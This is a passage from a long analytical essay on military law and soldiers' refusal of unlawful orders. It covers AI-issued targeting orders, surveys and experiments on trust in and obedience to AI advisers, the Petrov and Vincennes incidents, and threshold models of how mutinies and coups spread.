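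Law&Crime's *Astounded judges force DOJ lawyer to concede that Sen. Kelly never said* reports that Trump accused the six of "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH!" His press secretary later said he hadn't meant it. Federal prosecutors tried to indict the lawmakers, but a grand jury refused, as Cole (2026) reports in *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly*. Hegseth censured Kelly in January 2026 and started a process that could have reduced his retirement rank and pension.

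Kelly sued, and in February Judge Richard Leon blocked the punishment. He wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) that no court had ever extended the military's limits on free speech to retired personnel. The government relies mainly on *Parker v. Levy*, a 1974 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the punishment of a serving army doctor who had urged soldiers not to go to Vietnam. Reason's *D.C. Circuit Seems Disinclined To Let Pete Hegseth Punish a Senator* (2026) describes an appeal hearing in May at which two of the three judges clearly doubted that the precedent applied to Kelly. At the hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that Kelly had never used the words "disobey lawful orders". The appeal was still open in mid-September, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026).

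The lawsuit is about what retired officers may say, so even if Kelly won completely, a serving soldier wouldn't learn from the ruling which orders are illegal. Kelly's claim that the laws are clear holds only for extreme cases. Maurer illustrates this with the boat strikes, which most legal experts who commented on them thought were illegal. But a drone operator receives the order through the normal chain of command, and the order relates to a military mission and doesn't violate the operator's own rights. It therefore isn't patently unlawful by the manual's tests, and an operator who refused it would be taking a serious risk.

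An order to kill survivors in the water would be different. CNN and the *Washington Post* reported that Hegseth had ordered the killing of everyone on the first boat, and a second missile killed two survivors. Maurer argues that if Hegseth gave that order, the admiral in charge should have disobeyed it.

### Can software give an order?

Articles 90 and 92 cover orders from a superior officer or another member of the armed forces. Software is neither, so on a literal reading, ignoring its orders is not the crime of disobedience. Maurer found a similar gap at the top of the chain of command. The president and the defence secretary are civilians, so prosecutors would struggle to convict a general of disobeying a lawful order given directly by either. Prosecutors might have to charge dereliction of duty instead, and the court would then not start from the inference that the order was lawful.

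Software has no authority of its own, but soldiers who ignore its instructions are probably still disobeying an order, because some officer will have told them to follow it. If a colonel orders a gun crew to carry out every fire mission that a targeting system sends over the next three days, a crew that ignores a mission has disobeyed the colonel, and prosecutors can charge them with that.

The colonel is then the legal author of an order she has never seen. She set the area, the period and the permitted kinds of target, and the software selected the truck. If the truck was full of farm workers, she may not have had the knowledge or intent that a war crime usually requires, and the software can't stand trial. The accountability gap that angers civilians would then also exist inside the chain of command.

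A defence lawyer could attack the colonel's standing order directly. Officers can only give orders within their authority, and it is uncertain whether that authority includes letting an AI choose whom to attack. The official guidance for military judges treats an "arbitrary and unreasonable" order as illegal, so the lawyer might also argue that an order nobody can explain is arbitrary. A judge would probably reply that destroying an enemy truck has an obvious military purpose, even if an AI picked the truck.

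Grimal and Pollard suggest that a future AI could give orders to human combatants, though they are more interested in whether it should refuse orders. They expect such systems to make decisions well enough to count, at first sight, as conscious. But even a conscious machine would need a legislature to give it military rank.

An AI-issued order could also bypass the people who are supposed to catch bad orders. Maurer quotes Mark Hertling, a retired American general, who argues that officers have a special duty to judge whether the orders they receive are legal. Enlisted troops swear to obey the president and their officers, but the officers' oath does not include this promise. If software sends fire missions straight to a gun crew, the first people able to object may be enlisted soldiers with little legal training.

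### When nobody can see the grounds

Maurer also cites the law professor Mark Osiel, who considers an order manifestly unlawful if it would be criminal in any tactical situation. "Shoot the prisoners" meets that test, but "Fire at these coordinates" doesn't, even if a school is there, because the gunners can't see it.

For over a century, gun crews have fired at coordinates without seeing the target, but a crew in 1944 could at least assume that an observer had seen something and that an officer had believed him. If a model picked a house from patterns in phone records, and a commander approved it along with fifty others, there may be nobody who can explain why that house is on the list. The order could be unlawful because nobody checked the target properly, and still look routine to the crew.

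A soldier may know that a system makes mistakes without knowing which orders are mistaken. At the 10% error rate reported for Lavender, a crew that carries out 22 orders has about a 90% chance of attacking at least one person by mistake, if the errors are independent (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.9). But courts judge orders one at a time, and a 10% chance of error would hardly make any of the 22 manifestly unlawful.

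A mistaken target doesn't make an order unlawful. A commander who reasonably takes a civilian for a fighter has not committed the war crime of deliberately attacking civilians. The soldier's better argument is that the commander skipped checks the law required, but to make that argument she would need to know what happened at headquarters.

How much a soldier should have known is also disputed. Australian law excuses someone who obeyed an unlawful order if he didn't know it was unlawful and "could not reasonably be expected to have known". Walker-Munro writes in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* that rank and experience affect what a soldier can be expected to know. An analyst who has spent six months watching a system mislabel tractors as rocket launchers might be expected to recognise an unlawful order that an infantryman could be excused for following.

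Walker-Munro also wants armed forces to teach their personnel how these systems reach their recommendations. This should help personnel spot errors, but it would also make it harder for them to plead ignorance afterwards, which might lead soldiers concerned only with their own legal safety to avoid the training.

### Who has to check the target?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. It also requires an armed force to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. In 2023 the Pentagon added a section on verifying targets to the Law of War Manual, according to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*.

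Normally a gun crew neither plans nor decides on an attack. Headquarters has to verify the target, and the crew must stop only if they can see that something is wrong. An AI-issued order disrupts this division of duties because nobody at headquarters has decided on this particular attack. One interpretation is that the colonel who set the system's limits decided on it in advance. Another is that the crew are the first humans to decide anything, so the duty to verify the target falls on them.

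Armed forces would surely prefer the first interpretation, since the second would give every crew a legal reason to hold fire until somebody had checked. Another advantage of the first is that the colonel has staff, surveillance and lawyers, while the crew may only have a radio. But it is hard to see how she can verify a target the system hasn't found yet. If she can't, she would have to make sure somebody else verified it before the guns fired.

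Even if the duty fell on the crew, they would only have to do what was feasible, which is almost nothing with thirty seconds and no video. An armed force could therefore reduce its crews' legal duties by telling them less, which seems perverse. Walker-Munro would address this before the order goes out, by enabling personnel to check the system's output against other surveillance and by ensuring that no decision rests on the system alone. These are recommendations, so a soldier who refused an order couldn't win his case simply by showing that his commander had ignored them.

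The duty to take precautions can also count against someone who distrusts machines. Grimal and Pollard argue that future commanders will have to use AI to fulfil that duty. If a system distinguishes soldiers from civilians better than people can, ignoring its warnings could get civilians killed.

### A strike that a commander approved

Suppose a decision-support system proposes a strike on a house, a general approves it, and an artillery officer receives the order. The order is AI-recommended, but in law it is the general's own, and a court would infer that it was lawful just as if he had found the house himself.

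If the officer's drone feed shows patients queuing outside a working clinic, she should hold fire and report what she sees. The law would protect this refusal about as well as it protects any, because the strike would endanger patients. She would have the same protection if no computer had been involved.

She is in a much weaker position if she only suspects that the general approves everything the system suggests. She would have to persuade a judge that he had skipped feasible checks, and most of the evidence would be on classified systems that her own chain of command controls. Even proof that only civilians lived in the house might not win her case, because the general could have made a reasonable mistake.

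Commanders may not want a public trial over such a strike, but she can't rely on that. She would be safer asking how the system identified the house and requesting a lawyer's opinion before she refuses. If she fires, she will probably have a defence, because she only suspected something was wrong.

### An order that software sent

Suppose the gun crew under the colonel's standing order receives a fire mission against a truck, and no human has approved the mission. The crew holds fire and radios an officer to ask whether anyone has checked the target.

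This is probably the refusal in which AI's role helps the soldiers most. They can say that nobody with authority has ordered this attack and that nobody has verified the target. They have also asked for clarification, as American doctrine advises when a soldier thinks an order may be unlawful. Australian law requires soldiers to ask when an order is ambiguous, according to Walker-Munro. The prosecution would answer that the colonel's order was clear. If she had expressly told crews not to wait for confirmation, the prosecution would probably win, unless the judge decided that she had no authority to give that order.

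The crew may lose its best argument if a lieutenant comes on the radio and says "Confirmed, fire". The crew then has a human officer's order, and a court would infer that it was lawful, even if the lieutenant had looked at nothing except the crew's own message. An armed force worried about such refusals could have an officer confirm every mission without giving that officer enough time to check any of them.

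### A lawful order rejected because a machine wrote it

A lieutenant orders a driver to take fuel to a base by the northern road. The driver learns that software planned the route, and refuses because he won't take orders from a computer. American law doesn't protect him, because the order is lawful, the lieutenant issued it, and the driver's personal philosophy doesn't excuse disobeying it.

He also couldn't justify refusing by arguing that the software plans routes badly. Ford notes that soldiers can't refuse an order just because they think it is tactically unwise. Walker-Munro likewise distinguishes unlawful orders from merely negligent ones, which may expose troops to a high degree of risk. The driver can warn the lieutenant that the last route led into an ambush, but if she insists, he has to go.

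A soldier who would fight under human commanders but not under software would not qualify as a conscientious objector in the United States, where an applicant has to oppose war in any form.

In Germany, he could try to rely on Pfaff's case. He would have to show a serious conflict of conscience, and if the order is to deliver fuel, a dislike of computers would hardly count as one. A drone operator who refused to kill someone an algorithm had selected would have a much stronger case, because she could argue that such a killing violates human dignity.

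## Whether soldiers would refuse: surveys and experiments

Whether a soldier has legal grounds to refuse an order does not determine whether they will refuse it. Researchers can't ethically give soldiers a real unlawful order to test whether they would refuse, so the evidence comes from surveys, classroom experiments and a few historical incidents. Most of it concerns orders from people or advice from machines, and very little concerns orders from machines.

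### What American troops say about illegal orders

In June 2025 the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 Americans on active duty. *Just follow orders or obey the law?* (Carpenter and Santoso, 2025) reports that only 9% said they would "obey any order", while another 9% didn't know and 2% had no comment. The remaining 80% are presumably the basis for the Air Force Times headline *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025). UMass Amherst (2025) also says that 80% understand this duty.

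When the researchers asked troops to describe an unlawful order in their own words, 26% mentioned harming civilians. Another 15% gave other examples, such as torturing prisoners. About a quarter wrote more generally about a duty to disobey orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional.

Far fewer said they would refuse a particular order. Depending on the scenario, between a third and a half said they would disobey if told to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or drop a nuclear bomb on a city. Carpenter and Santoso find it remarkable that so many would refuse. But at least half did not commit to refusing, even though these orders are about as clearly illegal as an order can be.

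Troops' answers also depended on what they had just been asked or told. Of those who went straight to the nuclear scenario, 69% said they would drop the bomb, compared with 56% of those who had first answered questions about the duty to disobey. In a separate test, reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised their willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points.

If each version of the nuclear question went to about half the sample, a 13-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Thinking about the law may have changed what some troops would really do, or they may have wanted their second answer to match their first. Either way, a soldier's willingness to refuse does not seem to be a fixed trait that a survey can simply measure. A fire mission that consists of coordinates and a deadline does not remind soldiers of the law.

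Some respondents planned to disobey without openly refusing. They mentioned asking questions, creating diversions, going absent without leave and "becoming violently ill". A count of open refusals would miss much of this.

Soldiers face no penalty for refusing in a questionnaire, which probably inflates the number who say they would do it. UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders* quotes Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, calling whether troops would actually disobey "a murkier question". The survey could also undercount refusers, because professional soldiers may not like to admit to a researcher that they would disobey. It took place while troops were in Los Angeles during protests over immigration arrests, and several respondents wrote about the political situation in the United States. Their answers may partly reflect their views of the government.

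### Who can encourage soldiers to disobey?

In *Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership*, Oberfield (2026) studied how American servicemembers respond to a president who gives anti-democratic orders. Some remained committed to following orders, while others were open to disobeying.

He also tested whether pro-democracy messages would change servicemembers' views. A message from members of Congress of both parties made them more willing to disobey unlawful orders, while the same kind of message from military leaders had no effect.

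This is surprising because soldiers take orders from officers, not legislators. One possible explanation is that Congress has its own constitutional authority, while generals serve under the president whose orders are in question. But the lack of a detected effect doesn't show that generals have no influence, and a hypothetical general is easier to ignore than one's own commander.

The finding is of little use in judging the November 2025 video, because all six lawmakers in it were Democrats. Troops who supported the president could dismiss the video as partisan more easily than a message from both parties.

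### What makes officers trust AI

A soldier who distrusts AI would presumably find an AI-directed order easier to refuse. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) tested what raises and lowers trust in AI. In October 2023 he surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the armed forces choose many of their future generals and admirals. Lushenko, an army officer, says in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that he surveyed nearly 100 officers, and he cautions that the sample doesn't represent the US military as a whole.

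The study was a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary several features of a description at random to learn how much each one matters. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in an imaginary war against a powerful enemy. The descriptions varied in the technology's purpose, its precision, the degree of human control, the number of civilians killed and the number of soldiers saved. After each description, officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral.

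Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when a human shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Civilian casualties mattered most, lowering average trust to 0.47 at the highest level. International and American regulation raised trust by about the same amount compared with no regulation. Whether China or Russia had also adopted the technology made no difference.

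Lushenko stresses the officers' scepticism, and one wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But of the average scores he discusses, only the one for the highest civilian toll is below neutral. Even fully autonomous systems got a mildly favourable score, so these officers seem to have been wary of AI rather than likely to refuse to use it.

These results are also an imperfect guide to whether soldiers would refuse orders. Before rating the technology, the officers knew how many civilians it had killed, but a gun crew finds that out after firing, if at all. Officers may also lose trust in a system with a bad record and still carry out its next order.

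Lushenko also presents the study as being about strategic decisions, but the descriptions concern equipment that troops use in a war. He argues that officers' attitudes probably carry over from one level to another. That may be true, but using a tool is different from taking orders from it, and the experiment didn't test the difference.

Junior personnel may trust AI more. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students at civilian universities to become officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept a less accurate system if it contributed a lot to the mission. Their age or lack of wartime command experience might explain this.

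### Do cadets follow a machine's mistakes?

People don't always act according to how much they say they trust a machine, so Kahn and colleagues measured what people did when software gave them advice. They looked for automation bias, or over-reliance on the machine, and algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative.

The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and had to decide from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some recommendations were wrong.

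Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right and so couldn't have misled anyone. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and experience with AI may explain why the cadets performed better, but acknowledge that they haven't proved it. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets still performed better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five pictures are only a rough measure of skill.

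How thoroughly an adviser had been tested influenced the cadets more than whether it was an AI. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still going on. They did so in 6.5% of trials with an AI adviser and 6.1% with a human one. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is accurate, but the result also suggests that an armed force could make its personnel more compliant by exaggerating how well it had tested a system.

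#### A doubtful figure for algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected the AI's correct advice in about 45% of trials and conclude that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias. If so, soldiers would be more likely to ignore a good recommendation than to follow a bad one. But the number of trials behind the 45% figure looks wrong.

A trial can show aversion to algorithms only if the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer. The cadets judged 2,360 pictures. Half were easy enough to count in this analysis, and 44% of those came with AI advice, which makes about 519 trials. The researchers used 516, so they seem to have included trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who gave the right answer and kept it after the AI confirmed it would then count as averse to algorithms.

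If this reading is correct, the 45% figure is far too high. The finding on automation bias is safer, because participants were counted only if they switched to a wrong answer. But the experiment couldn't detect another form of the bias, in which people fail to act because a machine gives no warning. That form may matter just as much when someone is watching a screen for signs that a target is civilian.

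### Moral advice from a robot

Recognising aircraft is a matter of fact, but many people expect soldiers to resist a machine on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues tested this with 62 American military cadets in 2025. For three months the cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an adviser that helped them gather intelligence and check targets. The adviser was a robot with a human-like face for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21.

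The cadets then considered an imaginary war in which they had to choose who would die. They chose from a five-point scale. At one end, all 6 million soldiers died and all the civilians lived, and at the other, 4 million civilians died and no soldiers did. The three options in between divided the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Each cadet chose an option, read the adviser's recommendation to minimise total deaths, and chose again. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and the cadet made a final choice.

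Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer after the first recommendation. The share was 49% with the robot and 48% with the human, so the robot seems to have been just as persuasive. But the groups were small, and a rough calculation suggests the true difference could be as much as 25 percentage points in either direction. The study is good evidence that a robot can influence cadets' moral choices, but only weak evidence that it does so as much as a person.

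The influence was also limited. The typical answer moved one step, from sparing most of the civilians to a balance between soldiers and civilians, which was still far from what the adviser had recommended. Many cadets who would not change their answers said that soldiers had signed up to fight and civilians had not.

After the second recommendation, 28 of the 30 changed their answers again. Tossell and colleagues call this a "moral rebound" and suggest that it may protect people from a machine's influence. They also write that nearly half of the 30 showed a lasting change. Only one cadet in the whole study finished more willing to sacrifice civilians than at the start, so nearly all the lasting changes must have been towards protecting civilians. That was the advice the cadets had heard most recently, and it was closer to what most of them had believed to begin with.

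The rebound could also mean, less reassuringly, that the cadets followed the adviser both times. Every cadet got the recommendations in the same order, so the experiment can't show whether they were returning to their own values or deferring to the latest message. Giving half of them the civilian-protection advice first would have helped separate these explanations, as would including a group that answered three times without advice.

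In their explanations, some cadets expressed distrust of the robot even when its advice influenced the group. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But a cadet with a human adviser wrote, "He's an idiot," and another couldn't remember who the adviser was, so the human may have been a weak comparison for the robot. No more than 8% of cadets at any stage said that they had simply done as the adviser told them. However, people are often unaware of what influences them, and few cadets would want to admit to blind obedience in an exercise about ethics.

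### When a machine gives the instructions

People are free to ignore advice, so obedience studies test whether they follow orders. The standard method comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who in the early 1960s had an experimenter tell people to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but in the best-known version 65% of participants went up to the highest level.

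Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues in Poland adapted this procedure in 2023 and had a humanoid robot play the experimenter. Tossell and colleagues summarise the result as showing that robots in authority can get about as much obedience as humans. In an earlier experiment at the University of Manitoba, however, either a small robot or a person told participants to keep renaming computer files by hand, a deliberately tedious job. Just under half continued to the end with the robot, against 86% with the person.

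Differences in the tasks or the robots may explain this, as may the decade between the experiments. Neither experiment tested soldiers. Participants in both knew that human researchers were running the experiment, and may have obeyed the robot because they assumed the researchers wanted them to. An AI-issued order would raise much the same problem, because the crew would know an officer had put the software in charge.

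One of Milgram's variations may be a better guide to an order that arrives on a screen. When the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone, only about a fifth of participants obeyed to the end. Some of the others gave weaker shocks than instructed while assuring him that they were complying, which in an army would be foot-dragging. If distance weakens authority in the same way for soldiers, software with no officer nearby might get less obedience than a sergeant who is present. But the software might also record exactly what the crew did, which the experimenter could not check by telephone.

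Milgram's figures may exaggerate how readily people obey when they think someone is really suffering. Some participants later said they had suspected the shocks were fake, and those who believed the shocks were real were probably less willing to continue.

### Petrov and the Vincennes

Two incidents from the 1980s show what can happen when people overrule a machine in real operations. On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors, correctly, that it was a false alarm. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

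Petrov's job was to assess the warning and pass it on. He had no authority to launch anything, so he did not disobey an order to fire. He doubted the warning because he expected an American surprise attack to involve far more than five missiles, the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He later said he had been far from certain. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might have waited for better evidence, so nobody can know whether he prevented a nuclear war.

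On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the plane was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but the crew reported a fighter descending towards them. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of harmful algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. That slightly overstates what the software did, because the crew had to interpret the data themselves.

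The crew had reasons to expect an attack. They were exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats, and a year earlier an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark. The navy's investigators thought that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a large part. The crew may not have known that they were contradicting their equipment, so it is doubtful whether "aversion" is the right word.

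Petrov and the crew of the Vincennes both gave more weight to their expectations than to their instruments. Petrov's expectation was a good guide. Suppose he thought that the chance of an American attack in any given hour was one in 100,000, and that the chance of a new system raising a false alarm was one in 1,000. A false alarm was then a hundred times more likely than an attack, however certain the warning seemed. The Vincennes crew expected a fighter and so misread accurate data.

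Simply teaching soldiers to be more suspicious of machines would therefore not have helped in either case, because Petrov was already suspicious and the crew of the Vincennes needed to check the instruments again. A high refusal rate is also not in itself a sign of good judgement, so for an experiment to be useful, researchers have to count how often people reject correct orders as well as wrong ones.

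The two incidents can't show how common either kind of mistake is. They are famous because one could have ended in nuclear war and the other killed 290 people. Hardly anyone hears about it when an operator ignores a false alarm or accepts a true one.

### How a real AI-issued order would differ

The American studies measured what soldiers say they would do, how much officers and cadets trust AI, and whether cadets take its advice. None measured refusal of a real order from an AI, so predictions based on them could be wrong in several ways.

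| In the studies | With a real AI-issued order | The studies probably make refusal look |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing costs nothing | It may lead to a court martial | Too common |
| Survey questions describe obvious crimes | The crew may see only coordinates | Too common |
| Participants can ignore the AI's advice | An officer has told the crew to follow the software | Too common |
| Participants know which advice comes from an AI | The crew may not know AI's role | Too common |
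| Nobody is really in danger | The crew may watch people die | Too rare |
| People answer alone | They decide in front of their comrades | Too common or too rare |
| AI studies test officers and cadets | Enlisted soldiers may receive the order | Too common or too rare |

Comrades could make a soldier more or less likely to refuse. *Is support for authoritarian rule contagious?* (Dahlum, Hanson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Norwegian soldiers' support for authoritarian leaders depended partly on the views of the people around them. The researchers had randomly assigned the soldiers to rooms during basic training. A soldier who privately objects to an order might similarly give in if the rest of the crew seems content, or find courage if the others object too. Attitudes to government aren't the same as decisions about a strike, but the study shows that questionnaires can miss an important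 influence when they treat each soldier as a separate case.

The strongest reason to expect more refusals than the surveys suggest is probably that some soldiers watch their victims. Survey respondents can answer a question about bombing a city without having to see it, whereas a drone operator may have watched a family for hours before the order arrives. The effect would be weak for artillery crews, who rarely see their targets.

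An order from a machine might also provoke an objection that advice does not. A cadet who is happy to consult a robot may feel insulted, or morally troubled, when it tells him to kill someone. The advice experiments can't detect this, so they could make refusal look rarer than it would be. People in the Manitoba experiment did obey the robot less than they obeyed a person, but they risked nothing worse than boredom.

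The data may also be out of date. Kahn and colleagues surveyed their public sample in 2022, and Lushenko's surveys date from 2023, before the United States used AI to help choose targets on a large scale in Iran. Soldiers who have worked with such systems may trust them more because the systems usually perform well, or less because they have seen them fail.

Better systems could make users even less likely to refuse the mistaken recommendations that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of automation bias with software that was consistently accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Better software can still do less harm overall. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and its users catch half of them, so that 50 lead to bad strikes. If an improved version makes only 10 mistakes and users catch just one, 9 lead to bad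 strikes. There are far fewer bad strikes, but the share of mistakes that users catch falls from half to a tenth.

Real refusals of AI-issued orders are probably rarer than the survey answers suggest, at least among crews who can't see the target, though how much rarer is guesswork. Most of the clear differences point towards fewer refusals, and troops were reluctant to promise that they would refuse even flagrantly illegal orders from humans.

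An armed force could find out more in an ordinary training exercise. Gun crews would receive simulated fire missions and be told, at random, that the order came from an officer, from software, or from software with an officer's confirmation. A few missions would conflict with what the crew could see, such as a clinic on the drone feed, while the rest would be sound. Researchers would record refusals, delays and requests for confirmation in each group. The crews would know that nobody could get hurt, but they would be working under time pressure and in front of their own officers, which is closer to the real decision than answering a questionnaire.

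## How refusal spreads through an armed force

Soldiers deciding whether to refuse an order face what game theorists call a coordination problem, because each has to guess what the rest of the unit will do. The risk to each soldier falls as more refuse, since an army can't imprison a whole division and go on fighting. A hundred soldiers who all hate an order may therefore carry it out because each is waiting for the others to refuse.

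The risk to each person who refuses may rise before it falls as more people join, since refusing together can count as mutiny. Joining is probably most dangerous when only a handful have refused, because they can be accused of conspiracy but are too few to protect anyone.

### A hundred soldiers

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows that whether a riot spreads can depend on one person. The same reasoning applies to soldiers refusing orders. Each soldier has a threshold, the number of others who must refuse before he will.

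Suppose officers order 100 soldiers to fire on a crowd, and the soldiers' thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The soldier with threshold 0 refuses no matter what the others do. The soldier with threshold 1 sees one refuser and joins him. Two people have now refused, which is enough for the soldier with threshold 2, and the chain continues until all 100 have refused.

If a single threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first soldier still refuses, but nobody now has a threshold of 1. The two soldiers with a threshold of 2 see only one refuser, so they obey, and so does everyone with a higher threshold. The change raises the average threshold from 49.5 to 49.51 and reduces the number of refusers from 100 to one.

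In general, if r is the share of soldiers who have refused so far, the share refusing at the next step is F(r), the proportion whose thresholds are at or below r. Refusal stops growing when F(r) = r. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) states that for everyone to refuse, the number of soldiers willing to refuse must exceed the number who have already refused at every stage. The second unit fails this condition when one soldier has refused and only one is willing.

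Two units can be identical except for one soldier, yet an officer would probably call one mutinous and the other loyal apart from one troublemaker. An obedient unit may be one person away from refusing, and a survey of its members' average willingness to refuse can't show how close it is. Even 100 soldiers who would each refuse as soon as somebody else did would all keep obeying, because none of them would go first.

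Real people don't follow exact thresholds, so Macy and Evtushenko gave each person a probability of acting:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage of the group that has acted, and m sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. With m at 0.2, a soldier who needs to see two refusers but has seen only one has about a 45% chance of joining at each step. The altered unit has two such soldiers, so there is about a 70% chance that at least one joins, which can restart the chain. A little randomness made the results more predictable and sometimes started a movement without a committed instigator.

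Granovetter's article included no empirical test of the model. Nobody can measure a soldier's threshold before the order comes, so the model is more useful for explaining why mutinies surprise people than for predicting them.

It also assumes that everyone can see everyone else. Suppose the original 100 soldiers serve in ten separate crews, with thresholds of 0, 10, 20 and so on in the first crew, 1, 11, 21 and so on in the second, and the same pattern in the rest. The soldier with threshold 0 refuses, but each of his crewmates would have to see at least ten others refuse before joining him. The soldier with threshold 1 is in another crew and never hears about the refusal. Only one soldier refuses, although the same thresholds led all 100 to refuse before.

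### Coups and expectations

The political scientist Naunihal Singh applied similar reasoning to coups in *Seizing Power* (2014). He compiled a database of coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed officers in Ghana who had fought for or against several of them. According to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), most of these officers said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They said they wanted to avoid a civil war and to be on the winning side, so they backed whichever side they thought the other officers would back.

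Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes how a tenth of an army could win this way. The plotters seize important buildings and announce that the army is behind them. Most soldiers may prefer the old government, but they can't safely ask each other what they think, and the lack of open opposition seems to confirm the announcement. Another tactic is to gather the senior generals and declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup, expecting that nobody will object.

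Coup plotters have traditionally wanted control of a radio or television station. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh says that a broadcast works because each listener knows that everybody else has heard it. Ordinary military orders have this advantage too, because a soldier on parade knows that the whole unit heard the order, whereas refusers usually have to rely on rumours.

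The expectation of refusal can sometimes be enough to stop an attack, as it was in Moscow in August 1991. Hardliners in the Soviet government detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into the capital, while Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building. According to Singh, the plotters had much more force than Yeltsin, but his side spread misleading reports that large numbers of the plotters' officers and soldiers were deserting. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would refuse to attack the parliament, so they called off the assault, and the coup soon collapsed.

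Orbach accepts most of this theory but thinks Singh is wrong to dismiss ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data begin in 1950. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers had begun to think the rebels would win. The rebels lost their support when the emperor, whom officers regarded as divine, ordered the army to crush the revolt. In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized a television station, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

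The Japanese case fits Singh's theory better than it first appears, because soldiers can use shared beliefs to predict each other's behaviour. An officer who did not care about the emperor would still have known that his colleagues did, and could have abandoned the rebels for that reason alone.

### Refusal from below

| Case | Trigger | Organisation | Spread | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1917 | A failed offensive and orders to return to the front | None above the unit | Rumour behind the lines | No major attacks until autumn |
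| Kiel, 1918 | Fear of a pointless battle, then arrests | Councils formed during the revolt | Moving ships, marches and strikes | The monarchy fell |
| US troops in Vietnam | Losses in an unpopular war | Mostly small units | Imitation and quiet deals with officers | Weaker discipline, no general mutiny |
| General Xu, 1989 | An order to take armed troops into Beijing | None | None visible | Other officers led the troops |
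| Moscow, 1991 | A plan to storm parliament | Yeltsin's supporters | Media reports and rumour | The coup collapsed |
| Tunisia and Egypt, 2011 | Mass protests | Army leadership | From the top down | The presidents fell |
| Syria, 2011 | Orders to fire on protesters | Individuals, later rebel groups | Desertion, seldom by whole units | Civil war |
| Bahrain, 2011 | Mass protests | None visible | Very little | The monarchy survived |
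| South Korea, 2024 | Martial law | Officers acting separately | Several refusals within hours | Martial law ended by morning |

The French army faced smaller refusals before the mutinies of 1917. At Verdun between July and November 1916, it executed seven soldiers for collective indiscipline and convicted another 62, according to Chemin des Dames' *Questionnaire Complementaire Mutineries* (2017). The offensive of April 1917 then caused about 147,000 casualties in two weeks. In *Chemin des Dames/Mutinies*, Leonard V. Smith describes how soldiers refused to go up to the front line, gathered in open areas in the rear and demanded better food, more leave and peace. None of them demonstrated in the front line, where the Germans could have taken advantage.

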